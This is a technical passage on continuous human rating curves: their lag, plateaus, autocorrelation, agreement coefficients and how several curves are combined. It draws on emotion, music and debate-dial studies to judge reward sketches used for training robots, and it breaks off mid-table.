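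Averaging doesn't remove these errors, because many annotators make them in the same direction at the same time. When Booth and colleagues aligned the ten curves with Mariooryad and Busso's lag correction and averaged them, the result correlated with the true intensity at 0.906 in task A and 0.969 in task B. These correlations are high, but even after Mundnich and colleagues stretched and shifted the average to fit the truth as well as possible, it was typically off by about 0.07 in task A and 0.055 in task B, on a scale from 0 to 1. Brightness is very easy to judge, so ratings of how neatly a robot folds a cloth are probably further off.

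The ten annotators also agreed closely (agreement coefficient 0.97; Booth and Narayanan, 2020, *Trapezoidal Segment Sequencing*), so checking their agreement would not have exposed the errors they shared.

### Correcting the plateaus

People get the rises and falls of a curve right but its heights wrong, so Booth and colleagues' four-step correction replaces only the heights.

1. Align and average the curves, then find the stretches where the average is nearly constant.
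2. Ask people which of these stretches look more alike, three at a time.
3. Compute a height for each stretch that fits as many of the answers as possible.
4. Move each stretch to its new height and bend the parts in between to connect them.

In the last step, each point between two stretches is moved by an average of their two shifts, weighted by how far the curve has climbed from one to the other. Suppose the average curve has one flat stretch at 0.6 and the next at 0.8, and the comparisons move the first to 0.5 and leave the second at 0.8. A point at 0.7 is halfway up, so it gets half of the −0.1 shift and moves to 0.65.

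| Task | Curve | Pearson correlation with the truth | Spearman (rank) correlation | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | aligned average | 0.906 | 0.946 | 0.830 |
| A | corrected | 0.967 | 0.939 | 0.835 |
| B | aligned average | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.855 |
| B | corrected | 0.988 | 0.987 | 0.906 |

In task A, the correction clearly improved the ordinary (Pearson) correlation but not the rank correlation, which depends only on how the moments are ordered by greenness. In task B, it improved both. DeepMind's reward model learned from the ranking of moments within an episode, so a team that trains this way might gain little from the correction on some tasks, and would have to pay for a second round of human judgements.

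In the 2020 version, Booth and Narayanan reduce each person's curve to a sequence of "up", "down" and "flat", then take a majority vote at each moment. This avoids averaging the curves' heights, which they don't trust. The method raised the correlation from 0.90 to 0.96 in task A, but in task B it scored exactly the same as the plain average on every measure. This is probably because task B has no constant stretches to correct, and the same could happen with a robot that is always moving.

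Gupta's filter method did about as well as the aligned average in task A (0.903) and slightly better in task B (0.975). Mundnich and colleagues think the method benefits from a smooth true signal. This fits the errors above, since a filter can model an annotator's lag behind a gradual change better than it can model needless adjustments while the signal is constant.

More encouragingly, *Fifty Shades of Green* (Booth and Narayanan, 2020) found evidence that each annotator's distortion can be modelled as a monotonic function. People may stretch or squeeze the scale, but they still give more green a higher rating. This can hold only approximately over a whole recording, because an annotator may rate the same shade 0.5 early on and 0.6 later, which breaks the rule. The assumption is safer for moments that are close together.

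### Does the green screen predict other ratings?

Tracking a colour requires perception and motor control but little judgement. *Knowing Your Annotator* (Barthet, Trivedi and colleagues, 2023) turned the task into a one-minute screening test and added a second one in which people track the pitch of a tone. Ten researchers and ten paid online workers took both tests and then rated how engaging 30 clips of shooting games were. The tests predicted who would be a reliable annotator of engagement with up to 80 per cent accuracy. But "reliable" meant close to the median of the annotator's own group, since the clips have no true engagement curve. So the tests can probably catch people who are inattentive or have a broken mouse, but they can't show that the other annotators' engagement ratings are correct.

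A later analysis, *The Ordinal Annotation Game* (Pinitas, 2026), suggests that tracking colour or pitch differs from rating engagement. Pinitas reduced curves to up, down or no change in three-second windows and compared how often each annotator's label changed with how often it matched the majority. When 20 people tracked colour or pitch, those whose labels changed more often also matched the majority more often (slopes of 0.63 and 0.57), but when five researchers rated engagement, they matched it less often (a slope of about −0.98). Pinitas attributes this to everyone seeing the same colour change, whereas people who change their engagement ratings often are responding to private criteria.

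A simpler explanation may be how often each signal changes. If engagement seldom changes, the majority label is usually "no change" and anyone who moves the mouse wheel disagrees with it, whereas if the colour changes most of the time, the people who don't move the wheel disagree. Pinitas argues that the colour task rules out such an artefact because the processing was identical, but the two tasks used different stimuli. With five annotators, the result justifies caution about green-screen findings but does not refute them.

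### Resting hands, unreturned dials and the ends of the scale

Real curves have many flat stretches. Upham and McAdams (2018), in *Activity Analysis and Coordination in Continuous Responses to Music*, doubt that anyone can continuously listen, monitor their own reaction and report it. They think people decide on a gesture, carry it out without much monitoring, and then attend to the music again. In their data, the second-to-second changes in a typical curve had a kurtosis of 20.5. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and rises when most values are tiny and a few are very large, so raters mostly kept their hand still and occasionally moved it sharply. Vargas-Quiros and colleagues add that unbroken attention is exhausting over long periods.

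A plateau may therefore mean only that the annotator has stopped rating. *Quantifying the temporal dynamics of music listening* (Upham, 2011) excluded curves that never moved, but that rule misses an annotator who stops paying attention for half a minute. A reward model trained on these curves is fitted to every plateau as if the reward had stayed the same.

Annotators who don't return the dial to neutral, a habit Maier and Faas worried about, create especially misleading plateaus. If an annotator turns the dial up for a good grasp at step 60 of 200 and leaves it there, the remaining 140 steps get a high reward that may not be warranted. Leaving the dial up is correct if the curve measures progress and the robot still holds the block, but not if the curve measures how well the robot is moving at each moment, so the instructions have to specify which one to rate.

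Ratings also cluster at the ends of a bounded scale, and no later processing can recover the differences lost there. An unbounded scale avoids this, but rescaling its ratings can distort them. Barthet and colleagues rescaled each curve so that its lowest point became 0 and its highest became 1. If a curve stays between 0 and 10 apart from one jump to 50, this squeezes everything except the jump into the bottom fifth of the scale. If a curve hardly moves, rescaling magnifies hand jitter.

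### Unstable beginnings

The first seconds of a live rating mostly reflect the annotator forming an opinion and moving the marker from its starting point, usually the middle of the scale, to a suitable place. This move can be the largest change in the whole curve. In music studies cited by Upham and McAdams, Emery Schubert found a median orientation time of 12 seconds, and Bachorik and colleagues found that ratings took 8.3 seconds on average to settle. A delay that long would take up about half of a 20-second robot episode.

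People annotating robot episodes probably respond faster than Bachorik's listeners, who were told to wait until they were sure what they felt. People also need more time to judge a new piece of music than the fiftieth attempt to lift the same block. Still, robot episodes are too short to cut the first 12 seconds, as Upham and McAdams did. A team could instead show a few seconds of the motionless robot first, or start the marker at the value that fits the beginning of every episode, such as 0 for progress.

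Slow drift continues after that. Upham notes that people may change their criteria without meaning to, and then make corrections unrelated to what is on the screen at the time. This is unlikely to matter much within 20 seconds, but someone who rates several hundred episodes in a day may be stricter by the evening. Ranking moments only within an episode, as DeepMind did, protects against drift between episodes.

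### Smoothing added by the analyst

Researchers often filter a jittery curve before using it. This can undo a careful lag correction, because an ordinary low-pass filter delays the signal. Upham warns that a cutoff of a few hertz or lower can shift peaks by tenths of a second to tens of seconds. Running the filter over the curve twice, once forwards and once backwards, cancels the delay. This works only on recorded episodes, because the backward pass starts at the end of the episode.

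Keeping fewer points per second is often harmless. In one of Upham's examples, a music rating looked almost the same with one point per second as with ten, but visible features disappeared with one point every ten seconds. A robot's grasp can be over within a second, so one point per second would be too few to capture it.

Averaging across people also flattens the curve. Upham and McAdams show this with 35 listeners who rated how positive or negative a passage from a Liszt piano concerto sounded. The average covered less than two-thirds of the range that a typical listener used. During one ten-second stretch, it rose slowly while at least 9 of the 35 were lowering their ratings. At another moment, some ratings were high and others low, so the average stayed in the middle and looked like a shared neutral opinion.

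### How many independent ratings a curve holds

A 20-second episode with 10 steps per second gives 200 ratings, but most of them repeat their neighbours. The effective sample size is the number of independent ratings that would carry as much information. To calculate it, let r be the correlation between each rating and the next (the autocorrelation). In the simplest model, a first-order autoregressive series, each rating's distance from the mean is r times the previous distance plus a new random change. Ratings k steps apart then have a correlation of r^k.

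The mean of n independent ratings with variance σ² has a variance of σ²/n. In an autocorrelated series, each rating also shares variance with its neighbours on both sides, which multiplies this by 1 + 2(r + r² + r³ + …), or (1 + r)/(1 − r) for a long series. Setting the result equal to σ²/n_eff gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

For 200 steps and r = 0.9, this is 200 × 0.1/1.9, or about 10 independent ratings. For r = 0.98, it is 200 × 0.02/1.98, or about 2. (The formula is slightly pessimistic for short series. Exact sums give 11 and 2.7.)

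Such high values of r are easy to reach. The filter at the start of this section, with a = 0.1, produces r = 0.9 even if the annotator's target changes completely at random from one step to the next. Real targets change slowly, which raises r further.

Recording the dial more often does not add independent data. If r is 0.98 at ten ratings per second, it is 0.98¹⁰, or 0.82, at one per second. The curve then has 20 points, and the formula again gives 2 independent ones. In real data, Upham found that the average correlation between listeners was mostly the same with one point per second as with one every ten seconds. The extra points mainly made more of the correlations look statistically significant.

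The effective sample size measures only how precisely the ratings determine an average level, but a curve can also show when something happened. A curve that jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at the grasp and is otherwise flat has a very high r, yet the engineer may need to know exactly when that jump occurred. Some of the autocorrelation is also correct, because a half-built stack stays half-built for several seconds. Autocorrelated errors are the harmful part. If an annotator holds the dial 0.1 too high for five seconds, 50 labels share the same mistake, and training on all 50 does not cancel it.

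Still, the formula helps with planning. DeepMind's 894 sketched episodes of lifting a block contain about 179,000 ratings. For estimating an average, they were worth roughly 9,400 independent ratings if r was 0.9, and 1,800 if it was 0.98. Sketches avoid some problems of live ratings, but a line drawn with a mouse is smooth too. New episodes add independent information, so annotating more episodes is generally better than recording more points in each. Engineers should also test a reward model on whole episodes it has never seen. If they pick test frames at random, nearly every one will have an almost identical neighbour in the training data, and the model will look better than it is.

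### Why unrelated curves correlate

Autocorrelation also makes it easy to find relationships that don't exist. Two smooth curves each go up and down only a few times in 20 seconds, so they often move together by chance. With 200 independent pairs of ratings, a correlation above 0.14 is significant at the usual 5 per cent level. For two autocorrelated curves, the effective number of independent pairs is about n(1 − r₁r₂)/(1 + r₁r₂), where n is the actual number of pairs and r₁ and r₂ are the curves' autocorrelations. If n is 200, autocorrelations of 0.9 reduce the effective number to 21 and raise the threshold to 0.43, while autocorrelations of 0.98 reduce it to 4 and raise the threshold to 0.95.

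Upham and McAdams measured how strongly unrelated curves correlate, using more than a thousand ratings from five music studies. They compared 753 pairs of average curves from audiences who had heard different music, so any correlation was a coincidence. One pair in twenty correlated at 0.68 or more. Leaving out the first 12 seconds lowered this figure to 0.57, because ratings of different pieces tend to start in similar ways. Many published studies had set their threshold for a significant correlation below 0.17.

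They also compared a concert audience for the finale of Mozart's *Jupiter* Symphony with an audience watching a video of the same concert. The two average curves correlated at 0.85. Without the first 12 seconds, the correlation was 0.60, barely above the level that one in twenty unrelated pairs reaches.

Schubert pointed out this problem in 2002, but researchers kept testing such correlations as if the points were independent. Dean and Dunsmuir repeated the warning for studies of perception, movement and the brain in *Dangers and uses of cross-correlation in analyzing time series* (2016). The same problem affects lag estimates. If r is 0.98 per step, a curve still correlates at 0.82 with itself one second later, so cross-correlation gives a broad hump instead of a sharp peak. This is why Mariooryad and Busso's estimates barely distinguished a lag of three seconds from one of four.

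The quickest remedy is differencing, which replaces each rating with its change since the previous one. Among the unrelated music pairs, one in twenty correlated at 0.68 or higher before differencing, and at 0.25 or higher after it. The two *Jupiter* audiences also correlated at 0.25 after differencing, so their agreement was borderline at best. But differencing discards the height of the curve. Most of the changes are also close to zero, so a few big jumps determine the result, and Upham and McAdams therefore suggest using rank correlations on differenced ratings.

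Pre-whitening is more flexible than differencing. The analyst fits an autoregressive model to one curve, applies the same model to both, and correlates the residuals. In the first-order case, this means replacing y_t with y_t − r·y_{t−1}, and differencing is the special case in which r is 1. Dean and Dunsmuir recommend building a full model of how one series depends on the past of the other (a transfer function), but that is a lot to estimate from a 20-second episode.

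The third remedy is a control made from mismatched curves. Upham averaged 40 ratings, one from each of 40 sets of responses that differed in what people heard, what they rated, or both. The average still had bumps that looked meaningful on a magnified scale. Shuffling the points of a curve would be a poor control, because it removes the smoothness that causes the problem. Sliding a curve along and wrapping the end around to the front keeps the smoothness, but if the curve climbs from 0 to 1, it also creates an artificial drop where the old end meets the old start.

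The mismatched control matters most for robot progress curves, because nearly all of them rise. A straight line from 0 to 1 correlates at 0.97 with a curve that rises as the square of time, so two annotators who ignored the video and drew rising lines would seem to agree almost perfectly. Differencing helps less here, because a steady rise has nearly constant differences, which leave little to compare. A team can instead correlate one person's curve for an episode with another person's curves for different episodes of the same task. If mismatched episodes already correlate at 0.90, a correlation of 0.93 for the same episode is weak evidence that the annotators noticed the same mistakes.

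## How far annotators agree

Two people who rate the same recording usually agree moderately well on when things get better or worse, and less well on how good they are. In the emotion datasets below, one person's curve correlates with another's at about 0.3 to 0.6. Researchers often report reliabilities above 0.8 for the same kind of data, but those figures describe the average curve of a group, which is much steadier than any one person's. The lower figures apply to a robotics team that collects one curve per episode.

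### What the coefficients measure

The Pearson correlation divides the covariance of two curves by the product of their standard deviations:

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(x,y)}{\sigma_x\,\sigma_y}$$

The correlation between two annotators' curves is 1 whenever one curve is a raised, lowered or stretched copy of the other. Vargas-Quiros and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should not treat correlations as measures of agreement.

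The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) reduces the correlation if the curves differ in their average height μ or their spread σ. Valstar, Ringeval and colleagues (2016), in *AVEC 2016*, used it to score the entries in a yearly emotion-recognition competition:

$$\mathrm{CCC} = \frac{2\,r\,\sigma_x\,\sigma_y}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + (\mu_x - \mu_y)^2}$$

Suppose two annotators sketch the same episode, and the second draws everything at half the height of the first. If the first curve has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the second has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The correlation between the curves is 1, because the annotators agree on every rise and fall. The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) is 2 × 0.3 × 0.15 / (0.09 + 0.0225 + 0.0625), or about 0.51.

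The intraclass correlation (ICC) splits the variance of all the ratings into parts. Let σ²_M be the variance between moments, σ²_A the variance between the annotators' average heights, and σ²_E whatever is left over. The ICC is the share that comes from the moments, and it has two versions:

$$\mathrm{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_E^2}, \qquad \mathrm{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

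If one annotator always rates 0.2 higher than another, the agreement version is lower but the consistency version is unchanged. Both versions measure the reliability of a single annotator's ratings. Each has a counterpart for the average of several annotators' ratings, which gives a higher value, and papers don't always make clear which one they report.

Cronbach's alpha comes from questionnaire research and measures the reliability of the average of k annotators. If they all have the same spread, it depends only on k and on their mean pairwise correlation r̄:

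$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}$$

If the curves of 20 annotators correlate with each other at only 0.2 on average, their alpha is 20 × 0.2 / (1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 0.83. So if another 20 similar people rated the same episode, their average curve should correlate with the first group's average at about 0.83, even though any two of these 40 people may disagree about most of the episode.

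Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between annotators with the disagreement one would expect by chance:

$$\alpha_K = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For ratings on a continuous scale, D_o is the average squared difference between two annotators' ratings of the same moment, and D_e is the average squared difference between two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. The coefficient works for any number of annotators, even if some skipped moments. With a different definition of disagreement, it also works for categories and ranks.

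The table gives each coefficient for the two annotators in the example, one of whom draws at half the height.

| Coefficient | Value in the example | Does a constant offset lower it? | Does a difference in spread lower it? | Do more annotators raise it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | no | no | no |
| Cronbach's alpha (general form) | 0.89 | no | yes | yes |
| ICC, consistency, one annotator | 0.80 | no | yes | no |
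| ICC, agreement, one annotator | 0.51 | yes | yes | no |
| CCC | 0.51 | yes | yes | no |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.41 | yes | yes | no |

So the same two curves can look identical or only loosely related, depending on the coefficient. The correlation works well enough for a team that will use only the order of the moments, because it can ignore differences in height, but a team that will train a model on the heights themselves needs the CCC, Krippendorff's alpha or the agreement version of the ICC.

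Curves that are only on or off, such as a key held down during a laugh, need a different measure of agreement. Suppose one annotator marks a laugh from 2.0 to 3.2 seconds of a seven-second clip and another marks it from 2.4 to 3.6. They agree on 89 per cent of the frames, but most of those are frames that neither marked. Vargas-Quiros and colleagues therefore divided the time that both annotators had marked by the time that at least one had marked. In this example, that is 0.8 seconds out of 1.6, or 0.5. A robotics team could use the same ratio for stretches that annotators mark as failures.

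### Agreement about emotion

Six annotators rated the first five minutes of each recording in RECOLA, the collection of French video calls that Khorram and colleagues used to study lag. Valstar and colleagues report several coefficients for these ratings, which illustrate how much the choice of coefficient matters.

| Ratings | Mean correlation of two annotators | Mean CCC of two annotators | Cronbach's alpha for all six |
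|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal, raw | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| Valence, raw | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Arousal, normalized | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Valence, normalized | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.83 |

Valstar and colleagues call the reliability very strong. This is fair for the average of all six annotators, which the competition used as its correct answer. But a correlation of 0.40 between two annotators' arousal curves means that one accounts for only about 16 per cent of the variance in the other. They also report an ICC of 0.78 for raw arousal and label it as the single-annotator version. An alpha of 0.80 from six annotators implies a single-annotator value of about 0.40, so the 0.78 must also be for the average.

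The normalization in the lower half of the table corrects for annotators who rate higher or lower than the others. It raised the CCC most, as expected, but it also raised the ordinary correlation for arousal from 0.40 to 0.50. Shifting all of one annotator's ratings by the same amount can't change a correlation, so the annotators probably rated some recordings higher than their colleagues did and others lower. If people who annotate robot episodes do the same, a team can't correct an annotator's scale once and reuse the correction for every episode.

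How the ratings are normalized also matters. Ringeval (2016) first tried centring them on zero, which raised the CCC from 0.28 to 0.33 for arousal and from 0.37 to 0.43 for valence. But the share of positive valence ratings fell from 70.5 to 44.8 per cent, because centring makes the average rating neutral. If a robotics team centred each episode this way, a perfect attempt and a complete failure would get the same average reward. Ringeval's alternative is to centre everyone's ratings on a shared value, the average of the annotators' means, with more weight given to annotators who agree with the others. This removes the differences between annotators' average ratings, but a cheerful recording still gets a higher rating than a gloomy one.

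Agreement was lower in SEWA, whose recordings come from webcams in people's homes and offices. In *AVEC 2017*, Ringeval, Pantic and colleagues (2017) had six German annotators use a joystick to rate 64 German speakers from SEWA. The published average correlations between annotators are about 0.40 for arousal, 0.46 for valence and 0.50 for liking. But these averages include each annotator's correlation with themselves, which is always 1. Without it, they fall to about 0.28, 0.36 and 0.39. Ringeval and colleagues list no lag correction before this calculation, so some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in timing.

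Agreement also depends on what people rate. In *The SEMAINE Corpus of Emotionally Coloured Character Interactions*, McKeown, Valstar and colleagues (2010) mention that reliability differed between the five dimensions of emotion their annotators traced. *Appraisal Dimensions Generalise Better than Emotion Labels for Cross-Age Affect Recognition* (2026) reports agreement for a different set of dimensions. Within a sequence, annotators' curves correlated at 0.57 for goal conduciveness (how far events help a person reach their goals), 0.51 for coping and 0.45 for arousal. Agreement was lowest for novelty, probably because judging it requires more knowledge of the context. Goal conduciveness is the closest of these dimensions to a robot's progress, so its relatively high agreement is mildly encouraging for reward curves.

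The annotators in that study also gave each sequence a single summary rating. For arousal, the summary ratings correlated at 0.44 between annotators, almost the same as the curves. So rating every moment doesn't seem to have made people agree less than rating the whole sequence once.

High alphas can coexist with modest agreement in other datasets too. In *Dynamics of Collective Group Affect* (2024), annotators rated the mood of whole groups and reached alphas of 0.82 for arousal and 0.89 for valence, which the paper calls good. The same ratings showed only moderate agreement on weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and counts large disagreements more heavily.

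Some datasets look more reliable than the raw ratings were because researchers removed material on which people disagreed. Barthet and colleagues mention that Aljanaki and colleagues used Cronbach's alpha to drop annotations outside the majority cluster from DEAM, a music collection with crowdsourced ratings. For the core part of SEWA, according to *SEWA DB* (2019), the team selected video-chat segments on which at least three annotators from the speaker's own culture agreed. Both steps make sense for producing clean training data, but an agreement figure calculated afterwards is too optimistic for a robotics team that has to rate whatever its robot does.

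The pairwise correlation is also the figure to use for planning. If annotators' curves correlate at 0.40 on average, one person's curve should correlate with the average of a very large group at √0.40, or about 0.63. By the formula for alpha, a reliability of 0.9 requires about 14 annotators with RECOLA's raw arousal ratings and about 23 with SEWA's. Progress in stacking blocks is easier to judge than arousal, so robot episodes should need fewer annotators.

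### Agreement among debate audiences

Many of the reliability figures for debate dials, which look even better than those for emotion, don't measure agreement between viewers. Papastefanou gave German viewers wristbands with a green and a red button to use at home during three televised debates in 2008 and 2009. He cut the debates into one-minute slices, counted each viewer's presses in every slice, and calculated Cronbach's alpha as if the slices were questions in a questionnaire. For the first debate, with 33 viewers, alpha was 0.92. The other two debates had only 18 viewers each. Alpha was above 0.9 for every kind of press in the second and ranged from 0.68 to 0.93 in the third.

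A much larger field study during Germany's 2017 election campaign used the same approach. Viewers rated two debates on their own phones, and 1,191 viewers of one debate and 1,058 of the other provided usable data. With 30-second slices, alpha was between 0.83 and 0.98 for every politician. With five-minute slices, the lowest value fell to 0.71.

These alphas show that viewers who press often for a politician in one part of a debate also do so in other parts. That can happen without any agreement between viewers. If half the audience presses green whenever the chancellor speaks and the other half never does, alpha will be very high. If every viewer presses green at exactly the same moments, alpha can't be calculated, because viewers don't differ from each other. Using many slices also inflates alpha, so an alpha of 0.92 from 45 slices requires an average correlation between slices of only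 0.20.

Split-half tests come closer to measuring agreement. Researchers usually divide the audience into two groups and correlate the groups' average curves. Papastefanou lists results from the 1940s, including correlations of 0.95 to 0.99 from Hallonquist and Suchman, 0.80 and 0.94 from Hallonquist and Peatman, and 0.89 and 0.93 from Schwerin. These results are encouraging for a broadcaster who wants to know how an audience reacts on average. But if the average curves of two groups of 50 listeners each correlate at 0.95, the average correlation between two individual listeners could still be as low as 0.28. Smooth average curves also correlate by chance, as the comparison of unrelated music audiences showed.

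Changing the device makes a large difference. *Assessing reception and individual responses to media messages* (Maier, 2013) describes a comparison of two groups who watched the same German election debate in 2002, one using buttons and the other dials. The groups' average curves correlated at only 0.39 overall but reached 0.69 in key passages. Maier considers this a sign that both devices are reliable. Papastefanou is less convinced, noting that textbooks call even 0.6 low to moderate.

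Part of the gap may arise because a button returns to neutral by itself and a dial does not. Metz and colleagues later compared two more similar devices, a phone slider and a physical dial, in two randomly assigned groups and found a correlation of 0.77. A robotics team that changes its annotation tool halfway through a project should have some old episodes rated again with the new tool.

### Whether people agree with themselves

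If two annotators disagree, they may have different standards, or each may be inconsistent. Only repeated ratings of the same trajectory by the same person can distinguish these explanations. If an annotator's first and second reward curves for a trajectory correlate at 0.5, either curve is unlikely to correlate much better with a colleague's.

There is little evidence on how consistently people repeat their own ratings. Papastefanou cites Boyd and Hughes (1992), who showed people the same videos twice, a week apart, and found an average correlation of 0.53 between the two sets of ratings. But viewers rated their feelings the first time and the usefulness of the video the second time, so the figure reflects the change of task as well as any inconsistency. Fenwick and Rice (1991) found high correlations when people repeated their ratings, but Papastefanou could find no exact figures in their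 report.

A team could mix 20 old episodes into a normal day's work and learn how much of its annotators' disagreement comes from each annotator's own inconsistency. Annotators can see the whole episode before drawing anything, so they would make a second sketch a week later with much the same knowledge as the first. Live debate ratings are different, and some debate researchers consider repetition unsuitable for them because a viewer can't be surprised by the same debate twice. Averaging over more annotators reduces inconsistency, but only clearer instructions can settle whether a neat fold is better than a fast one.

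### Agreement on reward sketches

Cabi and colleagues found that their annotators agreed closely on which moments of an episode were better, but often used different scales. Because the scales differed, the researchers trained the reward model on the order of moments within an episode. They give no coefficient for either finding in the main text, so it isn't clear how close the agreement was or how much the scales differed.

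The finding is plausible because it resembles the result in RECOLA, where differences in the average level and spread of annotators' ratings lowered agreement on arousal from a correlation of 0.40 to a CCC of 0.28. Annotators should also agree on order more easily in robotics than in emotion research. It is obvious that a robot holding a block is closer to stacking it than one that has just dropped it, but much less obvious whether holding the block deserves 0.4 or 0.6.

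Differences in scale between annotators harm a model trained on the raw heights. Suppose one annotator gives a finished stack 0.9 and another, who draws at half the height, gives an equally good one 0.45. A model trained on both will predict about 0.68 for all finished stacks. It may then score an unfinished stack higher if it looks like those the first annotator rated at 0.7. Training on the order avoids this, because both annotators rated the finished stack above every earlier point in its trajectory.

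Agreement on order would be simple to measure with Kendall's tau. A 200-step episode contains 19,900 pairs of moments. If two annotators put 90 per cent of them in the same order and 10 per cent in the opposite order, tau is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. The team should leave out pairs with almost equal heights, since their order may depend on a hand tremor. As with correlations, the team should also check the result against sketches of mismatched episodes.

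Agreement is most informative on pairs of steps where the curve should fall. Agreeing that a successful episode ends better than it began shows very little. If annotators also agree that the robot's grip got worse between the third and fourth second, their curves contain information that a comparison between whole episodes would not provide. A single coefficient for the whole curve can hide poor agreement on these drops, so it would be worth calculating tau separately for the steps around mistakes.

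### Combining several curves

If several people have rated an episode, the simplest way to combine their curves is to average them. A common refinement is the evaluator-weighted mean, which gives more weight to annotators who agree with the others. Ringeval and colleagues first rescaled the SEWA curves so that every annotator had the same spread. They then calculated each annotator's average correlation r_k with all the annotators, set it to zero if it was negative, and combined the curves y_k as

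$$g(t) = \sum_k w_k\,y_k(t), \qquad w_k = \frac{r_k}{\sum_j r_j}$$

Suppose annotators A and B correlate at 0.6 with each other and at only 0.1 with C. The formula includes each annotator's correlation of 1 with themselves, so A and B each get an average of (1 + 0.6 + 0.1)/3, or 0.57, and C gets 0.40. The weights are then 0.37, 0.37 and 0.26, close to the 0.33 each would have in a plain mean. Without the self-correlations, the weights would be 0.44, 0.44 and 0.13.

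Including the self-correlations also makes it hard to exclude anyone. With six annotators, a person's average becomes negative only if their mean correlation with the other five is below −0.2, so someone who rates at random still has some influence. Based on the average figures for SEWA, the weights for arousal would range from about 0.15 to 0.20, compared with 0.17 for everyone in a plain mean, so the weighting changes little in a typical recording.

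Stronger weighting would reward conformity, even when most annotators are wrong. If five annotators miss a weak grip and the sixth notices it, the sixth gets less weight for agreeing less with the others. The green-screen experiment showed that annotators who agree almost perfectly can share the same errors.

Teams can also use time warping to line up the curves before combining them. The SEWA team used canonical time warping, which finds the component on which the warped curves correlate most strongly with each other and with features of the recorded face and voice. The combined rating therefore depends partly on those features, so a model that later predicts it from the same face and voice may score well because the warping adjusted the label to fit them. A robotics team that warped its curves to match the gripper's sensors would have the same problem, and should test its reward model on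 unwarped labels.

*Learning Annotation Consensus for Continuous Emotion Recognition* (2025) trains a neural network to combine annotators' ratings. One of its two datasets, COGNIMUSE, consists of half-hour segments from seven films. The network received the emotions that viewers had experienced and had to predict the emotions that the film was intended to convey, so it could learn from a standard other than agreement between viewers. A robotics team often has such a standard for the end of an episode, because it can check, for example, whether stacked objects are still standing. An annotator who regularly gives high ratings to stacks that fall over should get less weight, even if other annotators do the same.

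### What averaging hides

An average summarizes ratings well if annotators share an opinion and make independent errors, but poorly if they hold different opinions. Suppose a robot drops a block and picks it up again. Three annotators see a successful recovery and rate it 0.7, and three see a failure and rate it 0.1. The average is 0.4, which nobody chose. A reward model trained on that average would learn to score recoveries as mediocre, with no sign that people disagree about them.

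Debate audiences often split in this way. In Papastefanou's study, viewers who wanted a candidate as head of government pressed green for that candidate 80 times on average, compared with 25 times for the opponent's supporters. The counts varied widely within both groups, but the difference follows political preference, so it is more than random error. Adding more viewers would make the overall average more precise, but it still wouldn't describe either group.

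Cowie and colleagues argue that disagreement may accurately reflect differences in how people see the same display of emotion. They cite evidence that these perceptions vary with mood, emotional intelligence and culture, and consider it a serious mistake to discard a method because it reveals such differences. They accept that disagreement can also mean the task is impossible, in which case people fall back on whatever cues they can find. They suggest distinguishing the two by first testing the method with unambiguous recordings on a group of fairly similar people. If the group agrees, later disagreement probably reflects ambiguous recordings or real differences between annotators.

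A robotics team could check annotator agreement on ten episodes in which the robot obviously succeeds or fails. If the annotators' curves differ even there, the instructions or the tool need work. If they differ only on episodes with clumsy recoveries, the team should decide how it wants the robot to behave in those cases instead of averaging the curves.

Another option is to keep the disagreement in the data. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) trains models on RECOLA and SEWA to predict the distribution of the annotators' ratings as well as their average. Such a reward model could predict a reward of 0.4 for a recovery, with a wide spread, and the team could then ask people for more ratings of that behaviour or make the robot avoid it. With three to six annotators, however, the spread at any one moment is a rough estimate.

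### Why annotators must work independently

All these coefficients assume that annotators reach their ratings separately. If they influence each other, agreement rises without the ratings becoming more accurate. Davis, Bowers and Memon (2011) showed how strong such influence can be. They had 150 people watch a live debate between the three main party leaders before the 2010 British election. The experimenters controlled a moving line on the screen that supposedly showed the average reaction of a group of undecided voters, and made it favour Gordon Brown for one group of viewers and Nick Clegg for the other. The line strongly affected who viewers thought had won, and it also affected their preferred prime minister and how they intended to vote.

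The experiment measured opinions after the debate, not ratings at each moment. But a viewer who turns a dial while watching the audience's curve is at least as exposed to its influence, and networks such as CNN have shown these curves live.

Suppose, for example, that six annotators' curves correlate at 0.2 because they respond to the same episode, and the rest of their variance is independent error. Their alpha is 0.60. If a displayed curve unrelated to the episode adds a shared component with twice the variance of the shared response, the correlation rises to 0.43 and alpha to 0.82. By the usual standards, reliability has gone from doubtful to good, although most of the variance the annotators share now comes from the display.

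Annotators can influence each other even when there is no curve on the screen. Nearly all the earlier debate studies that Papastefanou found had gathered viewers in a lecture hall, a studio or a laboratory. He expects the presence of others to make people with firm opinions rate more emphatically, and people without firm opinions rate more often and less consistently. For this reason he had his own viewers watch at home, though some may still have had family or friends in the room.

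Annotators can usually sketch rewards separately, but their software could still influence their judgments. If it displays a colleague's sketch or the reward model's current prediction as a starting point, annotators may correct only the obvious mistakes. Their curves will then agree with each other and with the model, and the team won't be able to tell how much of that agreement comes from what happened in the episode. Annotators should finish their own curves before they see a colleague's or the model's.

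## What the height of the curve measures

Even when annotators work independently and agree closely, the numbers they give may not be rewards. A height of 0.8 may mean that the robot is moving well now, that it has completed 80 per cent of the task, that it will probably succeed, or that it is doing better than usual. Each interpretation requires a different training method, and a robot trained with the wrong method can learn to stop just short of finishing.

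### Four readings of the same curve

Suppose a robot that is bad at stacking grasps a block weakly and carries it halfway to the stack. Its chance of finishing was 10 per cent before the grasp and is now 30 per cent. The engineer gives a reward of 1 for a finished stack and 0 otherwise.

| Reading | Symbol | Height in the example | How to train on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at this instant | r(s, a) | 0 | maximize the sum over the episode |
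| Progress so far | Φ(s) | 0.5 | pay for increases, charge for decreases |
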